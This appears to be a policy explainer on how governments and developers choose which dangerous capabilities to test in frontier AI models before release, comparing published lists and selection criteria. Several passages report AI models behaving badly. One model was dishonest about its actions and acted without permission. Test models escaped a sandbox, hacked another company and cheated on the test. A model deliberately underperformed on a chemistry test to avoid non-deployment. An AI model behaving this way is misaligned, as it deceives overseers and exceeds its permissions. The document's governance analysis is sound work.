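# Choosing which dangerous capabilities to test before a frontier AI model is released

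## What a pre-release test list is for

A pre-release test list is a set of dangerous abilities that a developer or a government looks for in a powerful AI model before the public can use it. Each entry, called a capability area, describes something harmful that the model might do or help someone do, and is specific enough to test. Examples might include breaking into computer networks and helping someone make a biological weapon. Whoever controls the release uses the results to decide whether to release the model, when, and with what safeguards.

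*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A foundation model learns from broad data, such as large collections of text and computer code, and people can adapt it to many different tasks. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to be dangerous, and they wanted the duty to test to begin before anyone had proof.

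### Why a model's abilities are unknown until someone tests it

Programmers know which functions they have added to ordinary software, but developers of AI models don't write in each ability. They first train a model to imitate patterns in an enormous body of data, then use feedback and reward signals to push it towards more helpful answers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a two-part series by Carter Musheno that the Center for Strategic and International Studies published in 2026, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing such systems as "grown more than they are built".

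This kind of growth is only roughly predictable. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly with more computing power and data, but Anderljung and colleagues pointed to skills that had appeared quite suddenly, among them modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. Testing is needed either way, because a developer who knows a model's overall error rate still doesn't know whether it can find flaws in a given kind of software. A model might be good at more tasks than anyone can test, so someone has to choose which ones to test.

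Between the main training run and release, the developer trains the model further on feedback, adds filters and other guardrails, and runs its own tests. Outside testers may also get access, but they have little time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), described rigorous testing on tight pre-release timetables as a key challenge. The institute allowed one to two weeks for its quickest automated tests, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for the most intensive work with human experts. After release, customers train the model further on their own data, users find better ways to prompt it, and other companies connect it to new tools, so it can become more capable months after it passed its tests.

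### What a test can measure

Some tests measure what a model can do, while others measure its propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of testing methods, gives the example of a model that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. A coding test would show that the model can write such code, but not that it does so only when asked. The AI Security Institute says that working out whether a model will actually misbehave when it gets the opportunity is a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring what it can do.

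OpenAI ran into both problems in 2026. In August it slowed development of a model named Astra because of what the model might be able to do to computer systems (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Axios, 2026). In September it abandoned the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how that model behaved. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, Wall Street Journal, 2026), GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about its actions and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Tests of dangerous capabilities are not meant to catch conduct like this, so a model could show no dangerous capability and still be unfit for release.

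Tests of the model alone cannot show how much harm a dangerous capability would cause, because that depends on who is using the model, what they already have, and how good the defences are.

### Distance to harm

The second part of the CSIS series uses a gate and a ladder to illustrate how an actor becomes able to cause harm. The gate is the point at which a specified harm, such as the release of a lethal pathogen, becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder is everything that actor can use to get there: expertise, money, materials, equipment, staff and access. Hardly anyone starts at the bottom. A state weapons programme already has most of the rungs, while a novice has very few. An AI model can supply some of the missing rungs by explaining, planning, writing code or troubleshooting experiments, but it can't supply all of them. Someone who has learned from a model how uranium enrichment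 works still has no centrifuges. The same model may therefore be little help to an amateur but a great help to a well-equipped laboratory. The height of the gate represents only how hard the harm is to achieve, so a low gate may lead to a worse disaster than a high one.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of who could cause a particular harm, by what route, and which step AI makes easier. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they already had. In one study that CSIS cites, uplift on a single step was large. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 people worked in a real laboratory, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure. That trial used models from mid-2025,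 which are now well behind the frontier, so it offers less reassurance about newer models. Still, the difference between the two results shows why testers must say which step they measured.

Musheno argues that an evaluation should specify the harm, the actor, the resources the actor already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. It should also state which physical obstacles remain and whether the same ability helps defenders, as the ability to find software flaws does.

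The actor on the ladder can be an AI model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing one of its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models showed both dangerous capability and bad conduct, and they climbed most of the ladder without a human attacker.

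Many lists mix substantive capabilities, which lead directly to a specified harm, with enabling capabilities, which are general skills that strengthen many substantive ones. Grey and Segerie reproduce a 2023 list of nine dangerous capabilities that includes both. Giving usable instructions for building a biological weapon is substantive, while planning many interdependent steps over a long period is enabling. Long-range planning hurts nobody by itself, and paying customers want it. It belongs in the discussion because it strengthens so many substantive capabilities, but a tester who finds it has not yet found a particular danger.

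This account lacks a unit of measurement. Musheno counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", but does not say how much weakening is material.

### From the list to a decision

A test list affects a release through several steps, each of which can fail separately. Testers take an area from the list, test the model in it and compare the result with a reference point. Somebody then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait.

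The main difficulty in testing is elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. A model that fails with a plain question may succeed with a better prompt, extra training on similar tasks, or software that lets it use tools and correct its own errors. Testers may also have to bypass safeguards that would make the model refuse. The AI Security Institute used all these methods and still thought it was far from the best performance a determined user could get. So although a success proves that a model has an ability, a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too early. Some failures are also deliberate. In research by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo that CSIS describes, a model taking a chemistry test came across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it scored too well, and reasoned that it should get some of the answers wrong.

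A baseline is what the tester compares the new result with, which may be an earlier model, models already available, or people working without the model. A rise over the baseline is a marked increase if it is large enough, and certain enough, to require action. A capability threshold is a fixed level of ability that requires stronger safeguards, whatever earlier models could do. A model can improve greatly over the baseline and still be far below any threshold, or cross a threshold after improving only slightly on a predecessor that was nearly there.

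Astra went through the whole chain in early August 2026. OpenAI's framework already covered cybersecurity and had a threshold for it named "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a stated goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". After several days of testing Astra, and drawing on experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical.

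OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets requirements for each capability level. At High, the company may not release a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it plans no release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership decides whether to accept them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. For Astra, OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring and paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new security rules. It did this without having shown that Astra had reached the threshold. If it had waited for proof, work would have continued under the old rules.

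Weak safeguards can also delay a release. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because the classifiers it uses to detect misuse were not yet good enough for models of that ability. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company might extend the pause if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. The release decision therefore depends on both the model's ability, which a test list covers, and the strength of its safeguards.

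### From proposals to government tests

The idea is only a few years old. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine their models, and use the results to decide whether and how to release them. Britain's institute began building its testing team that November, and OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote frameworks too. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU recognised that governments had a role in setting thresholds. The US standards agency NIST reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major models before and after release, but these left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. New York and California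 have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that calls for classified tests of cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly avoids any mandatory licence. Officials completed the scheme in August, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). By October the administration had also dropped its request that American developers not share unreleased models with Britain's institute, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph.

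### What a fixed list offers and what it risks

If testers look for the same things each time, they can compare one model with the next and one company with another. Developers know what they will have to show and can plan for it. The people who build the tests can also start early, which they need to do because the work can't be done in the weeks before a launch. Experts have to write the questions and marking schemes, and testing human comparison groups takes a long time. Grey and Segerie cite a test of AI research skills in which the human participants spent more than 568 hours on seven tasks.

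Some of these benefits depend on the list being public. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House had not released its testing scheme a month after completing it. There are fair reasons to keep the details of a hacking test secret, but outsiders need to know the names of the areas tested and the rules for acting on a result to tell whether two models faced the same standard.

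A fixed list can leave out dangerous capabilities. Grey and Segerie warn that lists lean towards abilities people already understand, and that abilities can be more dangerous in combination. A model that can tell when it is being tested and can also deceive might hide a third ability. A list can also miss abilities within an area it covers. The AI Security Institute found that performance varied greatly between kinds of cyber task, so a low score on one kind was weak evidence of how a model would do on the others.

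Lists also go out of date, as do the tests they rely on. When FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came out in late 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of them, but within months OpenAI's o3 solved 25.2%. Britain's institute added criminal misuse and social destabilisation to its work on societal effects within about a year.

A government that wants a list of 10 to 15 areas to test has no settled list to copy. The federal tests deal with hacking, while Amodei has called for mandatory tests on cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The government also has to decide how deeply to test each area and how large an increase should lead to action. These choices constrain one another. Every extra area takes expert time away from the rest, and a rule that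 responds to small increases needs tests precise enough to detect them, which usually means more work on each area and room for fewer areas.

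## How existing lists divide up the dangers

Published lists of dangerous capabilities have between one and 14 entries, but most cover the same few dangers. Nearly all include biological weapons and cyberattacks. Most recent lists also include loss of control, meaning that a model acts against the wishes of its developer or user and neither can stop it. Authors disagree more about whether to include persuasion and models that do AI research. Otherwise, the lists differ in length mainly because some authors divide the same dangers more finely than others.

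### From nine capabilities to a few kinds of harm

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, is the source of the nine-item list that Grey and Segerie reproduce: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, including whether someone is testing it. Self-proliferation is the ability to copy itself and keep running outside its developer's control. The entries differ greatly in breadth. Weapons acquisition covers many kinds of weapon and every kind of user, while deception is one skill that a model might use alongside almost any of the others.

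Later authors moved towards describing harms. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six "tripwires", abilities that would call for strong and possibly costly safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a nonexpert on producing and releasing one, and helping a moderately resourced state programme to deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern cyber operations: greatly strengthening a state programme, and greatly speeding up the discovery and use of new software flaws. The fifth is making professional persuasion much more effective for the money spent, and the sixth is automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. Karnofsky sorted the six into four domains (chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and autonomy) and found that nearly all earlier proposals fitted into the same four.

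Karnofsky's list is short partly because it leaves out some abilities that another tripwire would give early warning of. A model that could do research unaided might be dangerous in many fields, but the list includes only research on AI.

Developers' own lists are mostly even shorter. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of 12 companies. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, sets thresholds for three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five more are under study, including long-range autonomy, nuclear and radiological weapons, and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Version 2 dropped persuasion, which the first version had tracked. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to a list that already covered weapons,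 cyberattacks and machine-learning research.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had formal thresholds in only two areas, AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, with cyber operations under investigation. By June 2026 Anthropic (2026) was recommending that governments make the largest developers test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. The second version of Meta's policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. The first version did not cover loss of control.

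Chinese authorities divide the dangers quite differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares company policies, lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, but China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has written one for the whole country. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself, in its application, or as secondary effects. This helps to show who should deal with a problem, but it is less useful for choosing tests because it doesn't start from what a model can do.

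### What the law requires

American and European laws define serious harms or require developers to assess risks, but mostly leave the choice of tests to developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as providing oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 comes closest to a list in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; it commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer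 or user. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing these risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance around the world.

Testers can learn little from a label like "cyber" alone, as the wording of the second clause shows. California's definition covers a model that attacks a network by itself, but it may not cover one that makes a human hacking team ten times more productive, because humans are directing the attack. That capability is one of Karnofsky's six tripwires.

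The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains two lists. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers who sign it must carry out an open-ended search for risks, which includes considering capabilities that might give rise to them. Appendix 1.3 lists 14 capabilities for use in this search, from offensive cyber skills to controlling physical systems, but developers don't have to test each one separately. They must also always include the four risks specified in Appendix 1.4, which are CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

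The shorter list has already become a template. METR (2025) drew mainly on the Code for a sample framework that companies may copy, which covers the same four risks. METR says it does not consider the sample state of the art. Company policies also gain legal weight when a law refers to them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses 12 such policies against 65 criteria, notes that legislation increasingly builds company policies into reporting requirements.

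The American federal government tests only for hacking. Its voluntary framework, which the White House completed in August 2026, measures how well the most advanced American models can do it. Rozen reported that Anthropic had disclosed the week before that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. An official did not immediately say what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it gives hacking one score or several. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* introduces a project that would add independent assessment and published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

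Britain's AI Security Institute works on more dangers but has no legal right to see a model. Its 2025 research agenda has six risk domains, including criminal misuse and the influence of AI on people. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British arrangements. The first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and the second is the lack of statutory powers for access to models.

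Two American proposals would go further. Under Anthropic's, developers would have to test their models against all four risks and publish a summary of the results. Anthropic later drafted a bill that would apply only to risks of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The other proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), is unsigned. Its main idea is a common hazard scale, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Government scientists and security agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards for each level. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that the safeguards matched the risk.

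| List | Date | Number of entries | Entries | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | 9 | Cyber-offence; deception; persuasion and manipulation; political strategy; weapons acquisition; long-horizon planning; AI development; situational awareness; self-proliferation | None (research paper) |
| Karnofsky | December 2024 | 6, in 4 domains | Nonexpert makes a chemical or biological weapon; state programme makes worse ones; cheaper persuasion; stronger state cyber operations; faster discovery or use of software flaws; automated AI research | None (proposal) |
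| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | 3, and 5 under study | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Company policy |
| Anthropic policy, version 2.2 | May 2025 | 2, and 1 under study | CBRN weapons; AI research | Company policy |
| EU Code, Appendix 1.4 | July 2025 | 4 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| EU Code, Appendix 1.3 | July 2025 | 14 | Offensive cyber; CBRN and other weapons; infringing fundamental rights; manipulation and deception; autonomy; learning new tasks; long-range planning; self-reasoning; evading oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automating AI research; handling several media; tool use; control of physical systems | As above; an aid to finding risks |
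| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | September 2025 | 4, and a separate approach to misalignment | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research | Company policy |
| Meta, version 2 | After November 2025 | 3 | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Company policy |
| AI Security Institute | 2025 | 6 | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse; autonomous systems; societal resilience; human influence | Government research; access is voluntary |
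| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 3 | CBRN help; cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight; evading control | Binding, but with no set tests |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 3 | Largely as in California | Binding from January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposal | June 2026 | 4 | Biological weapons; offensive cyber; loss of control; automated research and development | None (proposal) |
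| US federal tests | August 2026 | 1 | Hacking | Voluntary and unpublished |
| TC260 | September 2026 | 3 classes | Inherent, application and secondary risks | Guidance |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | 2026 | 3, each with hazard levels | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control | None (proposal) |

### Why the counts differ

The same source can give different totals depending on what is counted. Karnofsky lists four domains and six tripwires, and the EU Code lists four risks and 14 capabilities. Anthropic's two areas of May 2025 contained four thresholds, because each had a lower and a higher one. California's three routes become more if murder, theft and cyberattack are counted separately. So a government that asks for "10 to 15 areas" has not said how much danger it wants to cover, because it could reach 12 by adding new dangers to a list of four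 or by dividing the four more finely.

The list below comes from applying the second method to Anthropic's four categories. It is an illustration, and no government or company uses it.

| Broad category | Area | What a positive test might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1. Novice makes a known agent | An untrained person completes a safe task of similar difficulty with the model's guidance |
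| | 2. Expert makes a worse one | A trained team solves a safe design problem that it could not solve without the model |
| | 3. Buyer gets past controls | A harmless mock order gets through a supplier's screening |
| Cyber | 4. Finds unknown flaws | The model finds flaws in well-defended software that its makers had missed |
| | 5. Turns flaws into attacks | Given a flaw, the model builds an attack that works in a sealed laboratory |
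| | 6. Runs a whole intrusion | The model takes over a defended practice network without human help |
| | 7. Disrupts physical systems | The model interferes with a simulated water or power plant |
| Loss of control | 8. Hides its ability | The model scores badly on purpose and testers do not notice |
| | 9. Escapes | The model leaves a mock secure environment and keeps a copy running elsewhere |
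| | 10. Sabotages work | The model plants a fault in code and reviewers miss it |
| Automated research | 11. AI research | The model finishes a long research project unaided |
| | 12. Weapons-related science | The model plans and interprets a long series of safe experiments |

Each category is divided by a different criterion. The first two biological areas differ in who gets the help, while most of the cyber areas are stages of an attack. The loss-of-control areas are different actions a model might take against its developer, and the two kinds of research differ by field.

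Two abilities are worth listing separately if a model could plausibly have one without the other and if they would call for different safeguards. Novice and expert help with biology meet both conditions. A model might explain standard laboratory work well enough for a beginner to do it, yet be no help to a professional. A developer can protect against novices by having the model refuse dangerous questions from the general public, but an expert who asks such a question looks much like a legitimate scientist, so the developer has to check who its customers are. Finding software flaws and running an intrusion also meet both conditions. Software makers can repair flaws if they get the model early, but an intrusion may rely on stolen passwords, which those repairs won't stop. The case for separating areas 4 and 5 is weaker, because a model that understands a flaw well enough to find it is often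 close to being able to use it. Merging them would leave 11 areas.

Dividing Anthropic's four categories more finely would not add persuasion to this list, because none of them includes it. A list based on the EU's four categories would include manipulation but would not treat automated research as a separate category. A long list can therefore cover less than a short one, and whoever writes it has to choose the broad categories before subdividing them.

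A list can also use a hazard scale, which would make helping novices and helping experts two levels of one entry instead of two separate entries. This works when models gain abilities in a fixed order, so that any model at the higher level can also do what the lower level describes. Abilities in biology don't reliably follow such an order, because a model can greatly help a well-equipped laboratory but be of little help to an amateur. If the scale placed helping novices at level 2 and helping experts at level 3, no level would describe such a model accurately. Separate entries avoid this problem but require more tests.

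### Cutting too coarsely

A broad entry can hide a severe result among milder ones if testers average their scores. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of tasks in area 4, 60% in area 5, and 10% in each of areas 6 and 7, for an average of 40% across cyber as a whole. Its successor scores the same everywhere except in area 6, where it now completes 50% of the intrusions. A reader of the summary sees the average rise by ten points, to 50%, but the success rate at taking over a network unaided has increased fivefold. The AI Security Institute found that models performed very differently on different kinds of cyber task, which makes such a case quite likely.

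Testers can avoid averaging if they rate the whole category by its worst area. OpenAI's early framework, as quoted by Karnofsky, had an entry of this kind, which a model met by either helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or helping someone with basic training create a CBRN threat. But once a model has met the condition by helping beginners, a successor that can also help experts gets the same label. Google DeepMind has also moved towards merging levels in this way. Its 2024 framework had separate levels for helping amateurs and experts with biological threats, but in the 2025 version one level covered CBRN uplift.

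This matters most when the categories also determine a developer's duties. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would publish a new report for any widely released model that was "materially more capable" in one of the four categories than its earlier models. If capability is judged across the whole category, a developer could treat the fivefold rise above as immaterial. If a rise in any area within the category counts, the areas would have to be named, and the government would end up with a longer list.

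### Cutting too finely

Each extra area takes up experts' time and adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose each area's test has a one-in-twenty chance of showing a rise that isn't real, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 19% with four areas (1 − 0.95⁴) and about 46% with 12 (1 − 0.95¹²). Real tests overlap, so their errors would tend to occur together and the second figure would be lower. But a government that acts on any alarm will still act on false alarms more often as its list grows, unless it requires stronger evidence in each area.

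When areas overlap, a careless reader might count one danger twice. Area 12 in the illustration covers much of what area 2 does, so a model that became better at biology would trigger both. Testing similar areas separately can also be redundant. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, has nine risk areas and measures safeguards against chemical and biological misuse separately. A single attempt to get past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 5.7% chance of success in chemistry and 6.2% in biology, so the second test added very little for that model. But these figures measure safeguards, and a developer may train a model to refuse both subjects in much the same way. The model's skills in chemistry and biology could still grow at different speeds.

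Narrow entries also leave gaps between them. A list with "finds unknown flaws" and "runs a whole intrusion" may have no place for a model that excels only at tricking employees into giving up their passwords. A broad "cyber" entry would cover it, at least on paper. One remedy is to keep both layers, using the broad category to define what the developer is responsible for and the narrow areas to define what testers measure. The EU Code does roughly this, but its longer list consists largely of general abilities rather than narrower versions of the four risks.

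### Whether general skills should have entries

Most of the 14 capabilities in Appendix 1.3 are enabling ones, such as planning, tool use and learning new tasks. Shevlane and colleagues gave planning and situational awareness the same standing as cyber-offence, but the more recent lists mostly do not. OpenAI includes long-range autonomy among the subjects it studies, and Karnofsky's and Anthropic's proposals do not list planning.

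The argument for listing a general skill such as planning as its own entry is that it may improve before anyone notices its effects on a specific harm. An intrusion into a company network can take dozens of dependent steps, and a model that loses track halfway will fail even if it can perform each one. When planning improves, that failure may disappear suddenly. One planning test could then give warning about several areas at once, and it would cost less than repeating every expensive test.

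Nearly every new model plans better than the last, so if a list attached the same consequences to planning as to biological weapons, most releases would trigger the planning entry, and officials would soon learn to ignore it. There is also no particular safeguard to apply, because a developer can hardly make a model refuse to plan the way it can make one refuse to help with weapons.

Most enabling capabilities are therefore better used as screening tests. A gain in one would not by itself delay a release. After a large gain in planning, testers would return to areas 6 and 11, where planning matters most, and after a gain in tool use they might return to area 7.

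Automated AI research is hard to classify. Anthropic's definition covers research in fields that could accelerate or amplify the other three risks, which makes it an enabling capability, yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Karnofsky all give it its own entry. A separate entry is justified for two reasons. Unlike planning, automated AI research can change how quickly later models acquire everything else on the list, so a developer that waited for a specific harm to appear might have very little time to respond. Developers can also take specific precautions, such as protecting the model from theft and restricting its use inside the company.

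Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in SB 53, the EU Code and a bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Deliberate underperformance, in which a model hides what it can do, would normally come under that heading. But because it can mask any other ability, testers would have to look for it in all 12 areas, even if it had its own entry.

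## The criteria for putting an area on the list

A model might help people do thousands of harmful things, but a list has room for only a dozen or so. OpenAI, Karnofsky, Anthropic and the EU Code all give criteria for choosing. They agree that the harm must be severe and that there must be a plausible way for a model to cause it. They disagree about whether an area belongs on the list if nobody can measure it, if the danger already exists without AI, or if the damage builds up slowly.

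### The published criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a "tracked category", which it measures before each major release, only if the risk meets five conditions:

- Plausible: someone can trace how frontier AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or could exist, whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach a stated level of deaths or economic damage.
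- Net new: the same actor could not cause the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the damage at once, or no workable remedy exists.

A capability that fails one of these conditions but could still contribute to severe harm may become a "research category", OpenAI's version of a watch list.

The five conditions date from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems under development. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), where it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level for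 cybersecurity. In August, it had only been unable to rule that level out.

Karnofsky also has five criteria for a tripwire. It should rest on a plausible threat model, have very high damage potential, and be described clearly enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, the hardest practical test. The ability it describes should also be one that might emerge fairly soon and might need safeguards that are difficult to put in place. Anthropic chose its four categories because the potential harm is severe, difficult to reverse and plausibly enabled by frontier AI in the near term.

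Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses and people who use the model. Six contributing characteristics strengthen the case for including it: the risk grows with the model's capability, grows with its reach, moves fast, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate damage.

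These criteria overlap enough to merge into seven.

| Working criterion | OpenAI | Karnofsky | Anthropic | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable route to harm | Plausible | Plausible threat model | Plausibly enabled by frontier AI | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects |
| Severe enough | Severe | Very high damage potential | Severe | Significant impact, able to spread at scale |
| AI makes the difference | Net new | Adds to the risks society already faces | Not listed | Specific to the most advanced capabilities |
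| Hard to stop or undo | Instantaneous or irremediable | Part of damage potential | Difficult to reverse | High velocity; hard to reverse (both contributing) |
| Testable | Measurable | Can guide a limit evaluation | Not listed | Not listed |
| Soon enough | Not listed | Might emerge relatively soon | Near term | Trends count when identifying risks |
| Costly to prepare for | Not listed | Difficult safeguards may be needed | Not listed | Not listed |

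The merged set leaves out some of the Code's characteristics. It omits impact on the EU market because that is a legal condition other governments don't need. It also omits a model's reach because reach depends on how many people use the model, which is more a feature of the release than of the capability.

### Applying the seven criteria

An area needs a believable route to harm, set out in a threat model that specialists can check against past attacks. Breaking into computer networks easily meets this criterion, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's network in July 2026. Autonomous replication, which is close to what Shevlane and colleagues called self-proliferation, did not meet it in 2025, when OpenAI judged that the threat model was not yet mature enough and made it a research category. The Hugging Face incident weakens that judgement a little, because escape is an early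 step towards autonomous replication, although those models did not use their access to keep themselves running.

Evidence of severity comes from past disasters, adjusted for the number of people who could cause one with a model's help. Biological weapons meet the severity criterion, as OpenAI estimates that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions. Sexual images made without the subject's consent can do victims great harm, and the EU Code includes them among the examples that developers must draw on when looking for risks, but they don't meet the criterion because no single case comes near the damage thresholds now in use. Such harms still need to be prevented, and OpenAI says its other safeguards cover many risks below its own threshold.

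One criterion is whether AI makes the difference. This is called uplift, and testers can measure it in a controlled trial. Helping a novice make a known biological agent can meet this criterion, because novices could not make it before. Explaining an attack method that anyone can look up does not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that sets out how the company meets its legal duties, puts this kind of help in the lowest of three cyber tiers.

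A harm is hard to stop or undo if it spreads faster than people can notice it and respond. A contagious pathogen meets this criterion. Karnofsky gives large-scale fraud as an example that does not, because after the first incidents banks would spend more on detecting it, perhaps using the same AI, and could limit the losses before they became overwhelming.

An area is testable if a safe task can closely resemble the harmful one. Network intrusion is testable because testers can build a defended practice network and let the model attack it. Most testers cannot test nuclear weapon design because they cannot legally see the information they would need to mark the answers. Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass a limit evaluation and still be unable to cause the harm. But no practical way to find out would remain, so he argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the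 model can cause it.

Karnofsky judges which abilities might arrive soon by imagining a model that is as good as some kind of human expert and works remotely, with many copies running at once. Spying in person doesn't meet this criterion because it requires a body, but expert help with virology does. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 scored 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, compared with 22.1% for human experts.

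Which areas make the list depends partly on how far ahead developers look. In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level in any category, and less than 17 months later Astra had reached it in cybersecurity. When developers reassess their safety frameworks under the EU Code, they consider how they expect to develop their models, and how people will use them, over the next 12 months. Someone looking 12 months ahead in April 2025 could reasonably have left out unaided attacks on many well-defended systems. An annual review might have corrected the omission, but it would have left only about five months to build a test.

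Only Karnofsky uses the last criterion, costly preparation. If an easy measure removes a risk, a developer can simply adopt it and doesn't need a tripwire. Cybersecurity has come to meet this criterion. In August 2025 xAI considered Grok 4's ordinary policy of refusing harmful requests sufficient for cyber risks, because models were still much weaker than professionals at carrying out whole attacks. A year later OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and introduced monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

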